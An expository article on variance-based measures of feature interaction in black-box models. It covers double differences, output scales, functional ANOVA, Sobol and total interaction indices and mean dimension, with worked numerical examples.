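# Variance-based measures of feature interaction in black-box models and how they are estimated

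## Feature interactions and the variance of a prediction

Two features of a prediction model interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In a car insurer's model, for instance, a vehicle's age may raise the predicted claim rate for one brand but barely change it for another. Variance-based measures express the strength of an interaction as a share of the variation in the model's predictions. They come from the analysis of variance, which divides the spread in a set of outcomes among its possible sources, and from global sensitivity analysis, which attributes the spread in a model's output to its inputs.

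Much of the interest in these measures comes from machine learning, where many models are black boxes. In *VINE*, Britton (2019) uses the term for algorithms such as neural networks, whose reasons for a prediction are unclear. For measuring interactions, a black-box model is any prediction function f that someone can evaluate, or has fitted to data, without using its inner workings. It takes features X1 to Xd and returns one number, such as a price or the probability of a disease.

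### The model and the outcome it predicts

A question about interactions may concern the fitted model or the outcome it predicts, and the answers can differ. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, distinguish the fitted function from the target function, the rule that would predict best in the whole population. They warn that even a very accurate model can contain substantial interactions that the target lacks. Strong correlation between features is one cause. A model can reproduce a curved effect of one feature through an interaction between that feature and another that is nearly identical, and both versions fit the data almost equally well.

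Gao and Sun (2026) point out in *Beyond Interaction Scores* that noise also makes a fitted model show some interaction on nearly every pair of features, even when the data have none. They trained two models with the same algorithm on separate parts of a French motor insurance dataset. The strongest interaction in the first model was between vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of its pattern. The second model reproduced 3% of the pattern for vehicle age and region, the fifth strongest pair.

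Whether to measure interactions in the model or in the outcome it predicts depends on the user. Someone auditing a lender's model wants the interactions the model contains, spurious or not, because those drive its decisions, while a geneticist wants the ones in the trait. The definitions carry over fairly easily from one case to the other. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) allows the quantity under study to be either a black-box prediction, fully determined by the features, or a random outcome such as a human trait. Estimation differs more, because a model can be evaluated at any input, whereas researchers in social science and genetics often have only a fixed sample, as *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (Zhang and Gao, 2025) stresses. They then need different methods to estimate interactions in the outcome itself.

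### Additivity and the double difference

A function of two features is additive if it is a constant plus a function of the first feature plus a function of the second:

f(X1,X2) = c + a(X1) + b(X2).

An interaction is any departure from the additive form. The functions a and b can have any shape, so a steep or curved effect does not indicate an interaction. With more than two features, X1 and X2 do not interact if f is the sum of a function that does not depend on X1 and a function that does not depend on X2.

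Products such as X1·X2 are the obvious non-additive terms, but a function can be non-additive without containing one. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) gives the example of ReLU(X1 + X2), a common building block of neural networks that returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. It cannot be written as a function of X1 plus a function of X2.

The simplest check for additivity needs four predictions. Suppose a model predicts the probability of some event from two features, each either low or high:

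| | X2 low | X2 high |
|---|---|---|
| **X1 low** | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **X1 high** | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Raising X2 adds 0.1 to the prediction when X1 is low and 0.3 when X1 is high. The gap between these two effects is the double difference. Writing X1 and X2 for the starting values and X1' and X2' for the new ones, it is

f(X1',X2') − f(X1',X2) − f(X1,X2') + f(X1,X2) = 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2,

while every other input stays fixed. Starting from the effect of X1 instead gives the same number. In an additive function the constant and the one-feature terms all cancel, so the double difference is zero whatever values one picks. The converse also holds: if it is zero for every choice of values, the two features do not interact. For the ReLU function, with each feature moving from −1 to +1, it is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2.

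### Dependence on the output scale

Raising X2 doubles the prediction in both rows of the table. If the model's output were the logarithm of the probability, the double difference would therefore be log 0.6 − log 0.3 − log 0.2 + log 0.1 = log(0.06/0.06) = 0, and there would be no interaction. On the log-odds scale, log(p/(1−p)), which logistic regression uses, the double difference for the same four predictions is about 0.44. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) accordingly defines the absence of interaction separately for the probability, log-probability and log-odds scales.

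Epidemiologists have argued for decades about the scale on which to measure interaction, and their examples show that changing the scale can even reverse an interaction's direction. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) use data in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The double difference of the risks is +0.0299, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. On the ratio scale, however, the risk with both exposures is only 0.78 times what multiplying the separate risk ratios would predict. If both factors have an effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales. Saying that two features "interact" without specifying a scale therefore conveys little more than that both features matter.

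An interaction is removable if some transformation of the output makes the effects additive. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates this with simulated data in which the logarithm of the outcome is a sum of two features and noise. The interaction is significant in a regression on the raw outcome but not in one on the log outcome. An interaction that reverses the direction of an effect cannot be removed by any transformation that preserves the order of the output values. For example, in a British cohort discussed in *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007), one type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight (relative risk 1.54) and a lower risk among obese women (0.67).

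VanderWeele and Knol say the choice of scale depends on the purpose. Suppose a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in patients with one genotype and from 4% to 10% in patients with another. The drug multiplies the cure rate by 2.5 in both groups, but a hundred doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second, so a doctor with a limited supply needs the probability scale. Berrington de González and Cox put interpretability first, and would not take the cube root of an outcome just to remove an interaction unless the outcome was something like a volume. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, note that reporting guidelines for trials and observational studies recommend giving both absolute and relative effects.

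Machine learning has no settled convention for the scale on which to measure interactions. Gao and Sun use log-rates or log-odds, while other methods use the predicted probability. The same change in odds can change the probability by different amounts, a kind of mismatch that *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) describes. For example, a fivefold rise in the odds takes one person from a probability of 0.2 to 0.56 and another from 0.5 to 0.83. A logistic regression with no product terms therefore has no interactions in log-odds but usually has many in probabilities.

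### Variance and conditional variance

A double difference of 0.2 may be large or small, depending on how much the predictions vary overall. Suppose each feature in the earlier table is independently low or high with probability one half, so that all four cells are equally likely.

The variance of a prediction f is its average squared distance from its mean, Var(f) = E[(f − E[f])²], where E is the average over the input distribution. For example, if four equally likely predictions have a mean of 0.3 and their squared distances from it are 0.04, 0.01, 0 and 0.09, the variance is 0.035.

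The conditional expectation E[f | X1] is the average prediction among cases with a given value of X1. It is 0.15 when X1 is low and 0.45 when X1 is high. Because it varies with X1 from case to case, it has its own variance.

The conditional variance, Var(f | X1) = E[(f − E[f | X1])² | X1], is the variance that remains once X1 is fixed. When X1 is low, the predictions are 0.1 and 0.2, each 0.05 from their mean, so the variance is 0.0025. When X1 is high, the predictions are each 0.15 from their mean, so the variance is 0.0225.

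The law of total variance ties these together. The total variance equals the variance of the conditional means plus the average of the conditional variances:

Var(f) = Var(E[f | X1]) + E[Var(f | X1)], here 0.035 = 0.0225 + 0.0125.

Knowing X1 thus accounts for about 64% of the variance. The remaining 36% combines the effect of X2 alone with its interaction with X1, and separating the two requires dividing the variance further into components.

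Looking only at the variance a feature explains alone can be badly misleading. Gao and Zhao give the example of an outcome equal to W1·W2, where each factor is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average outcome is zero whether W1 is +1 or −1, so W1 alone explains none of the variance, even though switching W1 always reverses the sign of the outcome.

### A running example

A slightly richer function will serve as the example from here on:

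f = 2·X1 + X2 + 2·X1·X2 + X1·X2·X3,

where each feature is independently +1 or −1 with probability one half. The mean of f is 0 and its variance is 10. The table lists all eight predictions, along with the double difference for X1 and X2 when both move from −1 to +1.

| | X1 = −1, X2 = −1 | X1 = +1, X2 = −1 | X1 = −1, X2 = +1 | X1 = +1, X2 = +1 | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X3 = +1** | 0 | −2 | −4 | 6 | 12 |
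| **X3 = −1** | −2 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 4 |

The terms 2·X1 and X2 cancel, leaving the double difference (2 + X3)·(X1' − X1)·(X2' − X2). This is three times as large at X3 = +1 as at X3 = −1, so a global measure of the interaction between X1 and X2 has to average over X3 in some way.

Averaging the signed values is risky because they can cancel. For example, X1 and X3 appear together only in the term X1·X2·X3. They still interact, because, as *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) notes, wherever a higher-order interaction exists, all smaller sets of its features interact too. When X1 and X3 both move from −1 to +1, their double difference is +4 if X2 = +1 and −4 if X2 = −1. The average is zero, although the two features interact at every input.

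### Squaring, averaging and what they discard

Squaring before averaging solves this. It also lets one draw the two feature values at random instead of picking a particular low and high value. An independent redraw of X1, written X1', is a value drawn from the same distribution as X1, independently of everything else. Half the average squared difference between a quantity and its independent redraw equals the quantity's variance. For example, a feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability differs from its redraw by 0 half the time and by 2 in absolute value otherwise. The average squared difference is 2, and half of that is 1, the feature's variance.

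To measure an interaction, we draw a case, redraw the two features of interest, keep all other inputs fixed, and compute the double difference from the four resulting predictions. Over many such draws, the double difference averages to exactly zero, because swapping the old and new values of one feature reverses the sign of the difference and both orders are equally likely. The average squared difference is therefore the variance, and Gao and Zhao, like Zhang and Gao, base their measure on it. Friedman and Popescu's definition similarly uses the squared second derivative of f, which is the limiting case for very small changes in the two features.

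In the running example, X1 and X2 both change in a quarter of the redraws. In those redraws, the double difference is ±12 if X3 = +1 and ±4 if X3 = −1; in all others it is zero. Its average square is therefore 144/4 = 36 when X3 = +1 and 16/4 = 4 when X3 = −1, or 20 overall. For X1 and X3, the average square is 4 rather than zero. Dividing these averages by a constant and by the variance of f converts them to shares.

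Squaring loses information, most obviously the sign. A rule that returns 1 only if both of two yes/no inputs are 1 has a double difference of +1, and a rule that returns 1 if at least one of them is 1 has a double difference of −1. The first rule requires both features, while in the second either can substitute for the other, but the squares are identical. Keeping the sign would only partly help. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) found in synthetic tests that signed interaction values could not separate features that substitute for each other from cases where one feature switches the other off.

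The average square also doesn't show the shape of an interaction, which is why the textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* recommends measuring strengths first and then plotting the pairs of interest. Nor does it show where the interaction occurs. A double difference of 10 in 1% of draws has the same average square as a double difference of 1 in all of them. Oh describes a medical insurance model in which the interaction component of smoking changes sign at a body-mass index of 30. This is probably the most useful thing to know about it, and the average square alone would hide it.

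Every average also depends on a reference distribution, which specifies how often each input value occurs. In the table of probabilities, with all cells equally likely, both features change in a quarter of the redraws and the average squared double difference is 0.04/4 = 0.01. If X1 were high in only 10% of cases, X1 and its redraw would differ 18% of the time instead of 50%, and the average would fall to 0.0036 for the same model. An interaction score computed for one insurer's customers may therefore not hold for another's.

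The choice is harder when features are correlated. Redrawing them separately can produce inputs that hardly ever occur, and the model's predictions for these may be absurd. Britton's example is a child as tall as the tallest adult in a set of health records. Drawing replacements only from similar cases avoids this problem but, as Oh notes, changes what is being explained. When features are independent, as in the running example, the two approaches are equivalent.

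## Splitting prediction variance into main effects and interactions

In the four-cell table of probabilities, X1 alone accounted for 64% of the variance, and the other 36% combined the effect of X2 with its interaction with X1. Functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA) separates these two by expressing a prediction as a constant plus one term for each set of features. The variances of these terms add up to the variance of the prediction if the features are independent, but generally not if they are correlated.

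*Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) traces the analysis of variance to work by Fisher and Mackenzie in 1923 on factors with a finite number of settings. The extension to general functions goes back to Hoeffding's *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948), which studies statistics that average a function over all ways of picking a few observations from a sample. Sobol' reached the same decomposition in 1969 through numerical integration. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), he proposed a way to estimate how sensitive a function is to any group of its inputs. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (2001), he called the sensitivity indices "more or less evident" and considered the algorithm for estimating them the main breakthrough.

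### Building the terms by subtraction

The construction starts from the overall mean and subtracts what smaller sets of features already explain:

f₀ = E[f]

f₁(X1) = E[f | X1] − f₀

f₁₂(X1,X2) = E[f | X1,X2] − f₀ − f₁(X1) − f₂(X2)

The main effect f₁ is the amount by which knowing X1 shifts the average prediction. The pairwise term f₁₂ is the shift from knowing both X1 and X2, minus their two main effects. A three-way term is the average prediction given three features, minus the mean, the three main effects and the three pairwise terms. Higher orders follow the same pattern. The last term, for all d features together, is f minus all the other terms, so the terms sum exactly to f.

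In the table of probabilities, the mean is 0.3. The main effect of X1 is −0.15 when X1 is low and +0.15 when it is high, and the main effect of X2 is −0.1 when X2 is low and +0.1 when it is high. Adding these effects to the mean gives 0.05, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.55, whereas the model's predictions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The pairwise term is the difference, +0.05 when both features are low or both are high and −0.05 otherwise. The variances of the X1, X2 and pairwise terms are 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to the total of 0.035. The 36% of variance that X1 alone leaves unexplained is therefore about 29% from X2 alone and 7% from the interaction.

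The running example, f = 2·X1 + X2 + 2·X1·X2 + X1·X2·X3, has mean zero. Given X1, every term containing X2 or X3 averages to zero, so f₁ = 2·X1. Similarly, f₂ = X2, while f₃ = 0 because X3 appears only in the triple product. Given X1 and X2, the average prediction is 2·X1 + X2 + 2·X1·X2, and subtracting the main effects leaves f₁₂ = 2·X1·X2. The other two pairwise terms are zero, and the three-way term is X1·X2·X3.

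Here the ANOVA terms match the terms of the formula only because each feature averages to zero. The same model can have a different decomposition under another reference distribution. Suppose X1 were +1 in 90% of cases, which gives it a mean of 0.8. Given X2, the product 2·X1·X2 would then average 1.6·X2 instead of zero, and the main effect of X2 would grow from X2 to 2.6·X2. Its share of the variance would rise from 10% to 64%, while the share of the pairwise term would fall from 40% to 14%.

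Substituting the main effects into the pairwise term gives a formula in conditional expectations alone:

f₁₂ = E[f | X1,X2] − E[f | X1] − E[f | X2] + E[f].

This is a double difference, with averages in place of single predictions. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. The term for a set of features S adds the conditional expectations given each subset of S that leaves out an even number of its features, and subtracts those given each subset that leaves out an odd number.

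### Why the variances add up

Each term averages to zero over any one of its own features while the others stay fixed. For the pairwise term, averaging over X2 turns the first part, E[f | X1,X2], into E[f | X1], which equals f₀ + f₁(X1). The main effect f₂ averages to zero, so subtracting f₀ and f₁ leaves zero. Owen extends the argument to larger sets by induction. Only the step for f₂ needs independence, because f₂ averages to zero at every value of X1 only if the distribution of X2 does not depend on X1.

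It follows that any two different terms are uncorrelated. With X1 held fixed, f₁ is constant and f₁₂ averages to zero over X2, so their product also averages to zero. The same argument applies to any two different terms, because at least one feature belongs to one term and not the other, and the product averages to zero over that feature. In the running example, the product of 2·X1 and 2·X1·X2 is 4·X2, because X1² is always 1, and 4·X2 averages to zero.

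The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of terms. With all the covariances at zero,

Var(f) = Var(f₁) + Var(f₂) + … + Var(f₁₂) + … + Var(f₁₂…d).

Each variance on the right is called a variance component. It is the part of the prediction's variance due to one set of features acting jointly, beyond what its smaller subsets explain. A model with d features has 2^d − 1 components. In the running example, four of the seven are nonzero: 4 for X1, 1 for X2, 4 for the pair X1 and X2, and 1 for the triple. They add up to 10.

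Uncorrelated terms are not necessarily independent. In the running example, f₁ and f₂ together determine f₁₂. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, point out that products of three terms need not average to zero, and here f₁·f₂·f₁₂ equals 4 at every input. The split therefore holds for the variance of the predictions but not, for example, for their skewness.

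### First-order, closed, second-order and total indices

Sobol indices are variance components, or sums of them, divided by the variance of f. The first-order index of X1 is the share of the variance that X1 explains alone:

S₁ = Var(E[f | X1]) / Var(f).

By the law of total variance, this is also the average proportion by which learning the value of X1 would reduce the variance. In the running example, the first-order indices are 0.4 for X1, 0.1 for X2 and 0 for X3.

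The closed index applies the same formula to a set of features. For X1 and X2 it is Var(E[f | X1,X2]) / Var(f). Since E[f | X1,X2] is the sum of f₀, f₁, f₂ and f₁₂, the closed index adds the components of the set and all its subsets, here (4 + 1 + 4)/10 = 0.9. The second-order index keeps only the component of exactly these two features. Damblin and Ghione (2021), in *Adaptive use of replicated Latin Hypercube Designs for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices*, obtain it by subtraction:

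S₁₂ = [Var(E[f | X1,X2]) − Var(E[f | X1]) − Var(E[f | X2])] / Var(f) = (9 − 4 − 1)/10 = 0.4.

The same symbol can mean the closed index in one paper and the interaction index in another. Sobol′ writes the second-order interaction index as a plain S with two subscripts, while Damblin and Ghione use a plain S for the closed index and underline it for the interaction. The names also vary. *Sobol Tensor Trains for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Ballester-Ripoll, Paredes and Pajarola, 2017) lists "lower" and "first-order" as other names for closed indices, and "upper" for total ones.

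The total index of a feature is the average share of the variance that remains when every other feature is fixed:

T₁ = E[Var(f | X2,…,Xd)] / Var(f).

In the running example, X1 has the coefficient 2 + 2·X2 + X2·X3, which equals 5, 3, −1 or 1 depending on the other two features. Because X1 has a variance of 1, the conditional variances are the squares of these coefficients: 25, 9, 1 and 1. Their average is 9, so T₁ = 0.9. Adding the components that contain X1 gives the same answer, (4 + 4 + 1)/10. For a set of features, the total index sums every component that contains at least one feature in the set. It equals 1 minus the closed index of the remaining features, because the variance left after fixing those features is the part they don't explain.

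| Set of features | Variance component | Component as share | Closed index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| X2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| X3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| X1, X2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| X1, X3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| X2, X3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

A total index of zero means that the model's output does not depend on the feature at all, as Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022) note in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*. A feature whose first-order index is zero can still affect the output, as X3 shows. Sobol′ gives the example of a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. If both first-order indices are much smaller than the second-order index, this suggests that compounds containing both elements are important.

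Analysts often want to simplify a model by freezing features with small total indices at a constant. Sobol′ proved that the resulting mean squared error, as a share of the variance, is at least the total index of the frozen features. If they draw the constant at random from the feature's distribution, the error is less than three times the total index with a probability of at least one half. In the running example, freezing X3 at +1 changes the prediction by X1·X2·(1 − X3), which has a mean square of 2, so the error is 0.2 of the variance, twice the total index of X3.

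### The gap between total and first-order indices

The difference between a feature's total index and its first-order index measures how much the feature interacts with others, because it includes only the components that contain the feature and at least one other. In the running example, this difference is 0.5 for X1, 0.5 for X2 and 0.1 for X3. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) applies this measure to black-box models, treating a larger difference as a sign of stronger interaction.

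Much of the appeal of first-order and total indices is that there are few of them. A model with 20 features has only 40 of these indices but more than a million variance components. According to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022), sensitivity studies in practice consider only these two types of index.

What the gap cannot reveal is which features interact with each other. Consider two functions of four features, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability:

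g = X1·X2 + X3·X4

h = X1·X3 + X2·X4

In both functions, every feature has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.5, but X1 interacts only with X2 in the first and only with X3 in the second. Two features can therefore each have a total index well above their first-order index without interacting with each other.

Adding the gaps overstates the overall importance of interactions because it counts each interaction once for every feature in it. In the running example, the gaps sum to 1.1, which is more than the entire variance. The correct share is 1 minus the sum of the first-order indices, or 0.5 in this example. This share is zero only when the function is additive.

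Finding which features interact with each other requires an index for each pair, and 20 features form 190 pairs. The second-order index measures only the two-way interaction, so it is zero for X1 and X3 in the running example, even though they interact through the three-way term. The total interaction index also includes higher-order terms that involve both features.

How much variance the main effects and pairwise terms leave out depends on the model. Sobol′ showed that if one drops all terms above a certain order, the mean squared error, as a share of the variance, is the sum of the dropped components' shares. In the running example, keeping only the main effects gives an error of 0.5, and adding the pairwise term reduces it to 0.1. Ferrere and colleagues found in experiments on synthetic and real datasets that main effects and pairwise terms often captured most of the variance in a model's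 output. This may not hold for a given model, but one can check directly by summing its first- and second-order indices.

### Mean dimension

A single number can summarize how far a model is from additive. The mean dimension is the average number of features in a component, weighted by the component's share of the variance. For the running example,

(1·4 + 1·1 + 2·4 + 3·1)/10 = 1.6.

The mean dimension also equals the sum of the total indices, 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1, because each component counts once in the total index of every feature it involves. Computing it therefore requires only the d total indices, not estimates of all 2^d − 1 components. It ranges from 1 for an additive function to d for a function that consists entirely of a d-way interaction.

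An older measure, the effective dimension, is the smallest order such that the components up to that order explain nearly all the variance, typically 99%. It is 3 for the running example. Owen prefers the mean dimension because it is easier to estimate and makes finer distinctions. For example, two functions with an effective dimension of 2 may have mean dimensions of 1.03 and 1.05.

A function can look highly interactive and still have a low mean dimension. Sobol′ calculated the indices for a product of eight factors, one for each feature. Two of the factors range from 0 to 2, and the other six range from 0.75 to 1.25. Main effects account for about 78% of the variance, and the largest second-order index is 0.110. Hoyt and Owen's formula for products gives a mean dimension of about 1.2. It is this low because every factor averages 1, so each feature still has a clear effect when the others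 are averaged out. If the factors all averaged zero, the mean dimension would be 8.

The average also does not show how the variance is spread across orders. If the features are independent and take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, X1·X2 and X1 + X2·X3·X4 both have a mean dimension of 2, but the second has no pairwise component.

Hahn and colleagues tested whether a neural network has the same mean dimension as the function it learns. They used the Ishigami function, a standard test case with three inputs and a mean dimension of 1.24, and trained networks on 48,000 input-output pairs. The average estimate was 1.241. This was an easy case, with few inputs, plenty of data and no noise.

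Hoyt and Owen studied a larger network that recognizes handwritten digits from 784 pixels. For the ten scores that the network's final step converts into probabilities, they found mean dimensions between 1.35 and 2.0. Even at 2.0, interactions among 100 or more pixels could account for at most about 1% of the variance, since each would raise the mean dimension by at least 99 times its share of the variance. Hoyt and Owen concluded that the network mostly uses pixels one, two or three at a time. Hahn and colleagues note that the mean dimension stayed far below 784 under all 13 input distributions that Hoyt and Owen tried, which makes the finding more robust. However, all 13 treated the pixels as independent, whereas neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated.

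## Measuring an interaction by the variance of a double difference

In the running example, the second-order index misses the interaction between X1 and X3. The total interaction index captures it because it starts from the double difference. Write Δ₁₂ for the double difference of X1 and X2, with both features redrawn and all others held fixed. The total interaction index of the pair is

I₁₂ = Var(Δ₁₂) / (4·Var(f)).

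In the running example, Var(Δ₁₂) is 20 and Var(f) is 10, so the index is 20/40 = 0.5. For X1 and X3 it is 4/40 = 0.1, and it is the same for X2 and X3.

With independent features, the index always lies between 0 and 1. Gao and Zhao note that, for a function of two features, the index is 0 if and only if the function is additive, and it is 1 for the product X1·X2 when both features average zero.

### Why the index sums every component with both features

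Dividing by four makes the index equal to the combined share of all variance components that contain both features. The proof takes four steps.

1. Replace f by the sum of its ANOVA terms. The double difference of a sum is the sum of the double differences, so each term can be treated separately.

2. A term that lacks X1 has the same value at X1 and X1', so its double difference cancels. For the main effect of X2, for example, it is f₂(X2') − f₂(X2) − f₂(X2') + f₂(X2) = 0. Terms that lack X2 cancel in the same way, and only terms that contain both features survive.

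3. A surviving term such as f₁₂ appears four times, as f₁₂(X1',X2'), f₁₂(X1',X2), f₁₂(X1,X2') and f₁₂(X1,X2), twice with a minus sign. All four copies have the same variance, because a redraw has the same distribution as the original. Any two copies are also uncorrelated. They use different draws of at least one feature, say X1 in one copy and X1' in the other. If everything except X1' stays fixed, the copy with X1 is constant and the copy with X1' averages to zero, as ANOVA terms do over any of their own features. The product of the two therefore averages to zero. Four uncorrelated copies with equal variance have a combined variance of 4·Var(f₁₂).

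4. Copies of two different terms are uncorrelated too, for the same reason that the terms themselves are. The variances of the surviving terms therefore add up, and Var(Δ₁₂) is four times the sum of all components that contain X1 and X2.

In the running example, two terms remain in the double difference. The term 2·X1·X2 becomes 2·(X1' − X1)·(X2' − X2), whose square averages 16, four times the original term's variance component of 4. The term X1·X2·X3 becomes X3·(X1' − X1)·(X2' − X2), whose square averages 4, four times the original term's variance component of 1.

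Steps 3 and 4 require independent features. The formula can still be computed if the features are correlated, but the result is generally not a sum of variance components. For features that cause one another, Gao and Zhao instead redraw the independent source of randomness behind each feature.

### The inclusion-exclusion rule

The same index follows from total indices alone. Adding the total indices of X1 and X2 counts every component with both features twice. The total index of the pair counts each component with at least one of the features once, so subtracting it leaves exactly the components with both:

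I₁₂ = T₁ + T₂ − T₁₂ = 0.9 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.5.

For X1 and X3, the rule gives 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Fruth, Roustant and Kuhnt state this rule in *Total Interaction Index*, along with a version for closed indices. The total index of a set is 1 minus the closed index of the remaining features, so I₁₂ also equals 1 plus the closed index of all features except X1 and X2, minus the closed index of all features except X1, minus the closed index of all features except X2. In the example, this gives 1 + 0 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.5.

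T₁₂ has a minus sign because an interaction makes the mean squared change from redrawing both features smaller than the sum of the changes from redrawing each alone, although people often think of an interaction as a joint effect that exceeds the sum of the separate ones. In the running example, redrawing X1 alone changes the prediction by 18 in mean square, and redrawing X2 alone changes it by 12, but redrawing both changes it by only 20 instead of 30. Redrawing X1 already scrambles the terms it shares with X2, so redrawing X2 as well adds less than it would on its own. If the features did not interact, the mean squared changes would add up exactly.

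### Comparison with the second-order index

The total interaction index of X1 and X2 is 0.5, while their second-order index is 0.4. To see where the difference comes from, rewrite the running example as

f = 2·X1 + X2 + (2 + X3)·X1·X2.

When X3 is fixed at +1, the product X1·X2 has a coefficient of 3 and a variance component of 9. When X3 is fixed at −1, the coefficient is 1 and the component is 1. The average component is 5, which is half the variance of f. Fruth and colleagues state that, in general, the total interaction index is the average interaction component of the two-feature functions obtained by fixing all other features at random values.

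The second-order index averages the coefficient before squaring it. For X1 and X2, the average coefficient is 2, and its square is 4. This is 1 less than the average of the squared coefficient. The difference is the variance of the coefficient, which reflects how much the interaction between X1 and X2 changes with X3. For X1 and X3, the coefficient is X2, which is +1 or −1, so it averages to zero even though its square is always 1.

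The second-order index measures how much a pairwise term would improve an approximation. The total interaction index is better for deciding whether two features can be treated separately. The best approximation without any interaction between X1 and X2 keeps every ANOVA term that doesn't contain both, here 2·X1 + X2. Its error is (2 + X3)·X1·X2, which has a mean square of 5, or half the variance. For X1 and X3, a plot of the pairwise term would be flat, but treating the two features separately would still lose a tenth of the variance.

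A drawback of total interaction indices is that they overlap. In the running example, the indices of the three pairs add up to 0.7, although interactions account for only 0.5 of the variance, because the three-way component counts toward all three pairs. A component with k features counts k(k − 1)/2 times, so a single high-order interaction can produce many sizeable indices. Second-order indices don't overlap, so they can be added without double counting.

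### Larger sets and interaction graphs

The index extends to any set S of k features. The double difference becomes an alternating sum of 2^k predictions, one for each way of redrawing some, all or none of the features in S. A prediction has a plus sign if an even number of features in S keep their original values, and a minus sign otherwise. The index is

I_S = Var(Δ_S) / (2^k·Var(f)),

and it equals the combined share of all components that contain every feature in S. The proof is the same as for a pair, with 2^k uncorrelated copies instead of four. For a single feature, the formula reduces to half the mean squared change from one redraw, divided by the variance, which is the total index. For all three features in the running example, the triple difference is (X1' − X1)·(X2' − X2)·(X3' − X3). Its average square is 8, and 8/(8·10) = 0.1.

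Adding a feature to S can never raise the index, because fewer components contain the larger set. So if the index of a pair is zero, the index of every larger set that includes the pair is also zero. In a model with 20 features, a zero index for one pair rules out 262,144 components. Gao and Zhao suggest that this hierarchy could help in testing for absent interactions.

Fruth and colleagues draw the pairwise indices as a graph in which each feature is a point and the thickness of the line between two points shows their total interaction index. Groups of points that are all linked to one another indicate how the function splits into additive parts. The graph distinguishes the two functions from the previous section that have the same first-order and total indices. For X1·X2 + X3·X4 it links X1 with X2 and X3 with X4, and for X1·X3 + X2·X4 it links X1 with X3 and X2 with X4.

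Fruth and colleagues applied the graph to a simulation of sheet metal forming with five inputs: three material parameters, friction and blank holder force. Removing the weak links left one group of three inputs and two separate inputs. Building this structure into a kriging model, a statistical model that interpolates between simulation runs, reduced the model's root mean squared error by 30%. The result depends on the threshold for a weak link, but the gain in prediction accuracy is good evidence that the structure they kept was real.

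A graph of pairwise interactions cannot always show whether a function has a three-way interaction. For example, if each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the graphs of X1·X2 + X1·X3 + X2·X3 and X1·X2·X3 both link all three pairs. The index of the triple distinguishes the two functions because it is 0 for the sum of products and 1 for the triple product.

### Origins of the measure

The measure has been discovered more than once. Owen traces it to a 2004 paper by Giles Hooker, who used it to quantify the effect of dropping from a black-box function all interactions that contain a given set of features. It became known as superset importance because it sums the variance components of all the set's supersets.

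The formula based on squared differences came from work on numerical integration. Liu and Owen (2006), in *Estimating mean dimensionality of analysis of variance decompositions*, studied the mean dimension as a guide to how hard a function is to integrate by quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its sample points more evenly than random draws. Owen credits that paper with expressing superset importance as an average square.

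Fruth, Roustant and Kuhnt later gave the pairwise version its current name. Their paper *Total interaction index* explains it by analogy with the total index, which analysts already used to screen for influential features. The new index would let them screen for interactions.

Gao and Zhao came to the same quantity from genetics, as Zhao (2026) describes in *A Counterfactual Perspective of Heritability, Explainability, and ANOVA*. They began with twin studies, which estimate the heritability of a trait such as height as twice the difference between its correlation in identical twins and its correlation in fraternal twins. They then imagined a person's hypothetical twin, who has an independent draw of genes but exactly the same environment. Half the mean squared difference in the trait between the person and this twin, divided by the variance of the trait, is a measure of heritability and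 equals the total index of the genes. Gao and Zhao point out that the comparison with twin studies is only a heuristic, because real fraternal twins share half their genes on average.

This measure counts genes' interactions with the environment as part of heritability. Zhao considers a trait equal to β·G·E₂ + E₁, where G is a gene that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and E₁ and E₂ are environmental factors with mean zero. The gene does not change the trait's average value, so two standard definitions put the trait's heritability at zero. The twin comparison gives β²/(4 + 2β²), or one third if β = 2, all of it from the interaction between G and E₂.

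Gao and Zhao applied the inclusion-exclusion rule to genes and environment to isolate their interaction. They found that the result equals the variance of a double difference divided by four times the variance of the trait. When they shared their paper with Art Owen, he pointed out that this measure was Hooker's superset importance, expressed with Liu and Owen's formula.

### One probability measure for all the indices

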